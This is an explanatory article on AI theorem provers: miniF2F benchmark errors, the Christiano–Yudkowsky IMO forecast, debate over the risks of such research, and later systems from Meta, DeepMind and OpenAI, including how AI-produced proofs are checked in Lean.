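Errors like these were common in miniF2F too. In their 2025 audit, Ospanov and colleagues found 16 statements that could not be proved, 13 of them in the test half. They also judged 85 of the 244 test statements to be easier than the original problems, 45 of them excessively so.

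One of the unprovable statements says that if *r*^(1/3) + 1/*r*^(1/3) = 3, then *r*³ + 1/*r*³ = 5778. This is true with the cube roots taught in school, but mathlib defines powers to fit with complex numbers, which makes (−8)^(1/3) equal to 1 instead of −2. As a result, some negative values of *r* satisfy the assumption but not the conclusion.

Another AIME problem from 1990, one of the two that only the full-curriculum model solved, is among the simplified statements. It asks for the positive solution of

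1/(*x*² − 10*x* − 29) + 1/(*x*² − 10*x* − 45) − 2/(*x*² − 10*x* − 69) = 0

which is 13. The formal version adds the assumption that none of the denominators is zero. Lean defines division by zero to give zero, so without this assumption a prover has to rule out each of those cases before it can clear the fractions.

Errors in formal statements can lower or raise a prover's score. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) corrected 20 provably faulty statements from four datasets. Two recent provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also found that strengthening statements that were too weak lowered scores on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems.

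In miniF2F, the statements that were too easy affected scores more. Ospanov and colleagues ran five newer provers on the original test half and on a corrected version that still supplied the answers. All five did worse on the corrected version, and the lowest-scoring, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, fell from 50.0% to 41.0%. If the 2022 prover lost the same share of its proofs, its best test score would fall from 36.6% to about 30%. This estimate is rough because the provers work differently and the audit used statements translated into Lean 4, the next version of Lean. The translation may also have introduced errors. The gain from the loop is more reliable than the absolute score because the starting model and the full-curriculum model faced the same statements.

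Comparisons with newer provers are less reliable because several corrected versions of Zheng and colleagues' miniF2F benchmark are now in use. Google DeepMind evaluates its prover AlphaProof on a copy with all the known false statements removed. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports scores on another revised version. Ammanamanchi and colleagues noted that papers often do not specify which version they used.

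Even with perfect statements, a percentage score would hide large differences in difficulty, because each problem counts the same. Yousefzadeh and colleagues wrote Lean proofs of 13 IMO problems, ten of them in miniF2F. The easiest, from 1959, took 9 lines, and the longest, from 1985, took 1,310.

### Chains of two or three steps

Polu and colleagues thought the prover's main limitation was that it could not chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning. It solved hard olympiad problems only occasionally, and they described it as "still very far from being competitive with the brightest students".

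On the test half, going from 8 to 64 searches per statement added only 2.1 percentage points, or about five problems. The number of samples needed grows quickly when a proof requires several non-obvious tactics in a row. If the right tactic comes up once in 50 samples and the proof-size estimates don't help identify it, finding one such step takes about 50 samples. Two in a row take about 2,500 and three take about 125,000, while one of OpenAI's searches could try at most 4,096 tactics. Good estimates reduce these numbers by directing the search to the right states, but they must reflect progress long before the proof is complete.

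Mathematicians often split a long proof into shorter ones by first proving an intermediate lemma. The prover could do this too, but its lemmas were usually shallow. In its proof that the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … tends to 1, for example, it proved along the way that *n* + 1 is not zero so that it could clear a fraction. Polu and colleagues suggested studying how language models generate lemmas and designing searches that make better use of them.

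## Forecasts, and OpenAI's turn from Lean and back, 2022 to 2026

### Christiano and Yudkowsky's forecasts

OpenAI's announcement prompted Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to restate a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In November 2021 the two had argued about how suddenly AI would advance, and the IMO was one of the few near-term questions on which they disagreed. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave a probability of under 8% that an AI could win gold at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and recorded Yudkowsky's figure as over 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge. Yudkowsky set aside the Challenge's open-source rule, which could have excluded a system good enough to win.

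Christiano first estimated under 4% and raised the figure after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. In some years, solving four of the six problems is enough for gold, and some problems are much easier for a program than for a person. Christiano expected programs to solve most geometry problems and most three-variable inequalities, such as the 1964 inequality that OpenAI's prover had just proved. With four contests to try, one favourable set of problems might be enough. A reader who had served on the jury of another olympiad thought a specialised solver might have solved five of the six problems in 2015.

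The forecast stayed low because the hardest problems, especially those that fit no standard method, seemed very hard for machines to Christiano. He gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests. That usually meant problem 6, but it meant problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. He would have been much less surprised by a bronze or silver medal, which he put at perhaps 20%.

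Christiano scored the disagreement in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two forecasts. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit of credit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit. Neither had studied the question closely, and Christiano thought it reasonable for observers to change their minds very little about whose judgement to trust.

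A win would have changed Christiano's views about AI more. If it happened, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. But he did not think a win would be much evidence about whether progress is smooth in heavily funded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment.

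In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores at that year's IMO. A prediction market on the question rose to 93% and later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome. Yudkowsky had given the better forecast, though his 16% still meant he thought a win was unlikely. Both systems were language models that wrote their solutions in ordinary prose, whereas Christiano had feared a win through specialised methods and a lucky paper.

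Christiano's other forecast held. In 2025, both systems failed on problem 6, a combinatorics problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved problem 6 in 2024, but that year problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule. AlphaProof did not solve problem 3.

The open-source condition affected other forecasts. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) kept this condition, and in October 2025, three months after the two gold-level results, its estimated date was still August 2026.

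### Whether such research is dangerous

The release also divided people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. One critic called the work misconduct and asked OpenAI to stop, arguing that it brought dangerous AI closer. The critic reasoned from the known correspondence between proofs and computer programs that a machine that could solve mathematical problems would not be far from one that could write AI systems.

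Defenders thought this was among the safer kinds of AI research, because a system that works only on mathematics has little need to model people and so would be less able to manipulate them. It might also produce mathematics that helps make later systems safe. The critic replied that the hard part of AI safety is working out what to define and which theorems to state, and that a proof assistant does not help with that. One defender answered that a system good enough at proving theorems might learn to propose conjectures and definitions too, as human mathematicians do.

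The defenders' argument depends on treating mathematical ability as separate from general ability. It applied reasonably well to the 2022 prover, which could only produce Lean tactics, but much less well to the systems that won gold in 2025, because those were general language models.

### Better provers in Lean

Nine months after OpenAI's release, Meta AI (2022) announced that its prover, HyperTree Proof Search, had solved ten IMO problems, five times as many as any earlier system. It also proved 67% of the statements in miniF2F's validation half. The best published score had been 47.3%, which OpenAI reached with 64 searches per statement.

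Meta's prover used a version of Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the strongest Go programs. It alternated between proposing steps from a state and estimating how likely that state was to lead to a proof. It also kept training on the kind of problem it was trying to solve. One of its IMO proofs concerns positive whole numbers *a* and *b*. If 7 divides none of *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, but 7⁷ divides

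(*a* + *b*)⁷ − *a*⁷ − *b*⁷

then *a* + *b* is at least 19. The prover assumed the opposite, that *a* + *b* is at most 18. This leaves only 153 pairs of numbers, and a few simplification tactics could deal with the cases. The original problem, from 1984, asked contestants only to find one pair with the two divisibility properties, so the formal statement is really a different problem.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, dealt with the shortage of statements that had limited OpenAI's prover. DeepMind trained a language model to translate ordinary problems into Lean, instead of paying people to translate exercises, and produced millions of statements. Even a poor translation gives the prover something to practise on, as long as Lean accepts it as a statement. For hard contest problems, AlphaProof also generated variations and trained on those it could prove, which gave it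 the easier practice problems that OpenAI's prover had lacked.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points, one short of gold. But people had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, far beyond the contest's time limit.

By 2025, miniF2F was too easy to separate the best provers. ByteDance's Seed-Prover proved nearly all of its problems that year. Researchers moved to harder tests, such as the Putnam, an American competition for university students. In *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, Liu (2026) announced a system that proved all twelve of the 2025 Putnam problems in Lean. It used general models, including Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, and none trained specially for Lean.

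Formal provers also began to prove new results. The startup Axiom Math built AxiomProver, which translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then looks for a proof there. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported in May that five journals had accepted human-written articles containing its proofs.

### OpenAI's proofs in ordinary language

Two of the 2022 paper's authors left OpenAI and started companies. Stanislas Polu founded Dust, which builds AI assistants for businesses. Jesse Han founded Morph Labs and later Math, Inc., which also uses Lean. According to Lean's own timeline, Math, Inc.'s system Gauss formalised a proof about how densely spheres can fill 24-dimensional space. OpenAI does not appear to have explained publicly why the 2022 programme ended.

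OpenAI's next steps in mathematics used ordinary language. In 2023 its researchers trained a model to judge written solutions one step at a time, using human labels for each step. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error with rewards) to reason at length before answering.

At the 2025 IMO, an experimental OpenAI model read the official problems and wrote proofs under the contestants' time limits, without Lean or any other tool. Three former IMO medallists graded the solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model and gives its score as 35 points out of 42, which was the minimum for gold.

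Two of the researchers explained at the time why they valued a general method. Alexander Wei argued that proofs several pages long are hard to verify, and that progress on them required training methods that do not rely on a clear-cut check. Noam Brown contrasted the model with programs that had mastered Go or poker, which took years to build and could do little else. A vice-president of research added that little of the work had been specific to the IMO. These are reasons to prefer a method that carries over to subjects with no equivalent of Lean, but they are not evidence of how well a Lean prover might have done.

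But a proof in prose needs a qualified reader to check it. Former medallists could grade proofs for six olympiad problems, whose solutions were already known, while research mathematics is harder to grade. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research-level problems of a challenge called First Proof, and acknowledged that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

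### Formalising an argument already found

Lean could check such proofs if someone translated them, but translation had always been slow. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cites a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week. In 2026, language models began to do most of the translation.

Translating an argument into Lean is a different task from finding it there, as Meta's divisibility problem shows. Suppose a mathematician has already noticed that

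(*a* + *b*)⁷ − *a*⁷ − *b*⁷ = 7*ab*(*a* + *b*)(*a*² + *ab* + *b*²)²

The rest of the argument is short:

1. The left side is divisible by 7⁷, and 7 divides none of *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. So 7⁶ divides the squared factor.
2. It follows that 7³, which is 343, divides *a*² + *ab* + *b*², so this expression is at least 343.
3. Since (*a* + *b*)² is larger than *a*² + *ab* + *b*², it is more than 343. But 18² is only 324, so *a* + *b* is at least 19.

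To formalise this, a model writes the identity and each of the three steps as separate lemmas and proves them one at a time. A standard algebra tactic checks the identity. If Lean rejects a lemma, the rejection shows which part of the argument needs repair. A prover that starts from the bare statement has none of these intermediate goals, so it would have to find the identity itself or, like Meta's prover, do without it.

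A written argument supplies the non-trivial steps, and the 2022 prover could rarely chain more than two or three of these. Formalizing the argument can still take a great deal of work, because a research paper skips routine details and relies on earlier results that may not be in mathlib.

OpenAI followed this order for the ten results it announced at the start of August 2026. An internal version of its model Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to write them up, and the model then formalised each one in Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, a claim about when an infinite group can be recovered from an algebra built from it. It also gives new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions.

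In September OpenAI did the same with a much larger problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can. In the solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks as its velocity grows without limit, while the total energy stays finite.

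About 10,000 AI agents, running an unreleased model, worked on the problem together. They found the argument about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise the proof and check it in Lean. OpenAI described the unreleased model as "significantly more capable" than Astra, so the weaker model could formalise an argument that the stronger one had found. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

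### The October papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 problems, all by an unreleased model that had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that many of the proofs came with Lean formalisations and that more would follow. OpenAI estimated that the average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning. It also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results.

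OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day of the October release, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI had warned in its notes to the collection that some unformalised results "could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the collection.

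Published figures for the share of papers with Lean proofs disagree because they count different things. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), a French news article, counted papers whose main result had passed a Lean check. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer gave a share with a "complete" Lean certificate but did not state what it was a share of. The Xena project blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counted papers with any Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, one of the proposers of the IMO Grand Challenge, started the Xena project to teach mathematicians Lean.

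| Source | Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actu Alt Plus | 8 October | 162 of 722 papers (22%) | main result checked in Lean |
| Leech and colleagues | 10 October | 42% | "complete" certificate, of papers or problems |
| Xena | 12 November | about 45% of 722 papers | some Lean code |

The two October figures would nearly agree if Leech and colleagues were counting problems, since 42% of 372 is 156. Xena's figure, which corresponds to about 325 papers, is higher partly because it includes incomplete formalisations, and OpenAI may also have added formalisations by November. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from later in the paper.

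Even when the code does state the main theorem, someone has to compare the two versions. Xena illustrates the danger with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

Lean counts zero as a natural number, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the theorem statement as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. Other mistakes, such as an extra assumption, could make a hard theorem easy to prove, as happened with some of miniF2F's problems.

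The amount of reading needed to check a formal statement varies enormously. One of the October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues noted that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses mathlib's definition of the function, which leaves little room for error. Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. That formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

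For the classification, the proof is evidence that the statement is right. If a definition accidentally left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would not accept any proof of it. But a definition that let in too much would not make the theorem false, so the proof does not fully replace reading the definitions.

The code also has to run. When the AI company Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, it produced 13 million lines of Lean and asked Xena's author to look at them. The author's own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile the proof.
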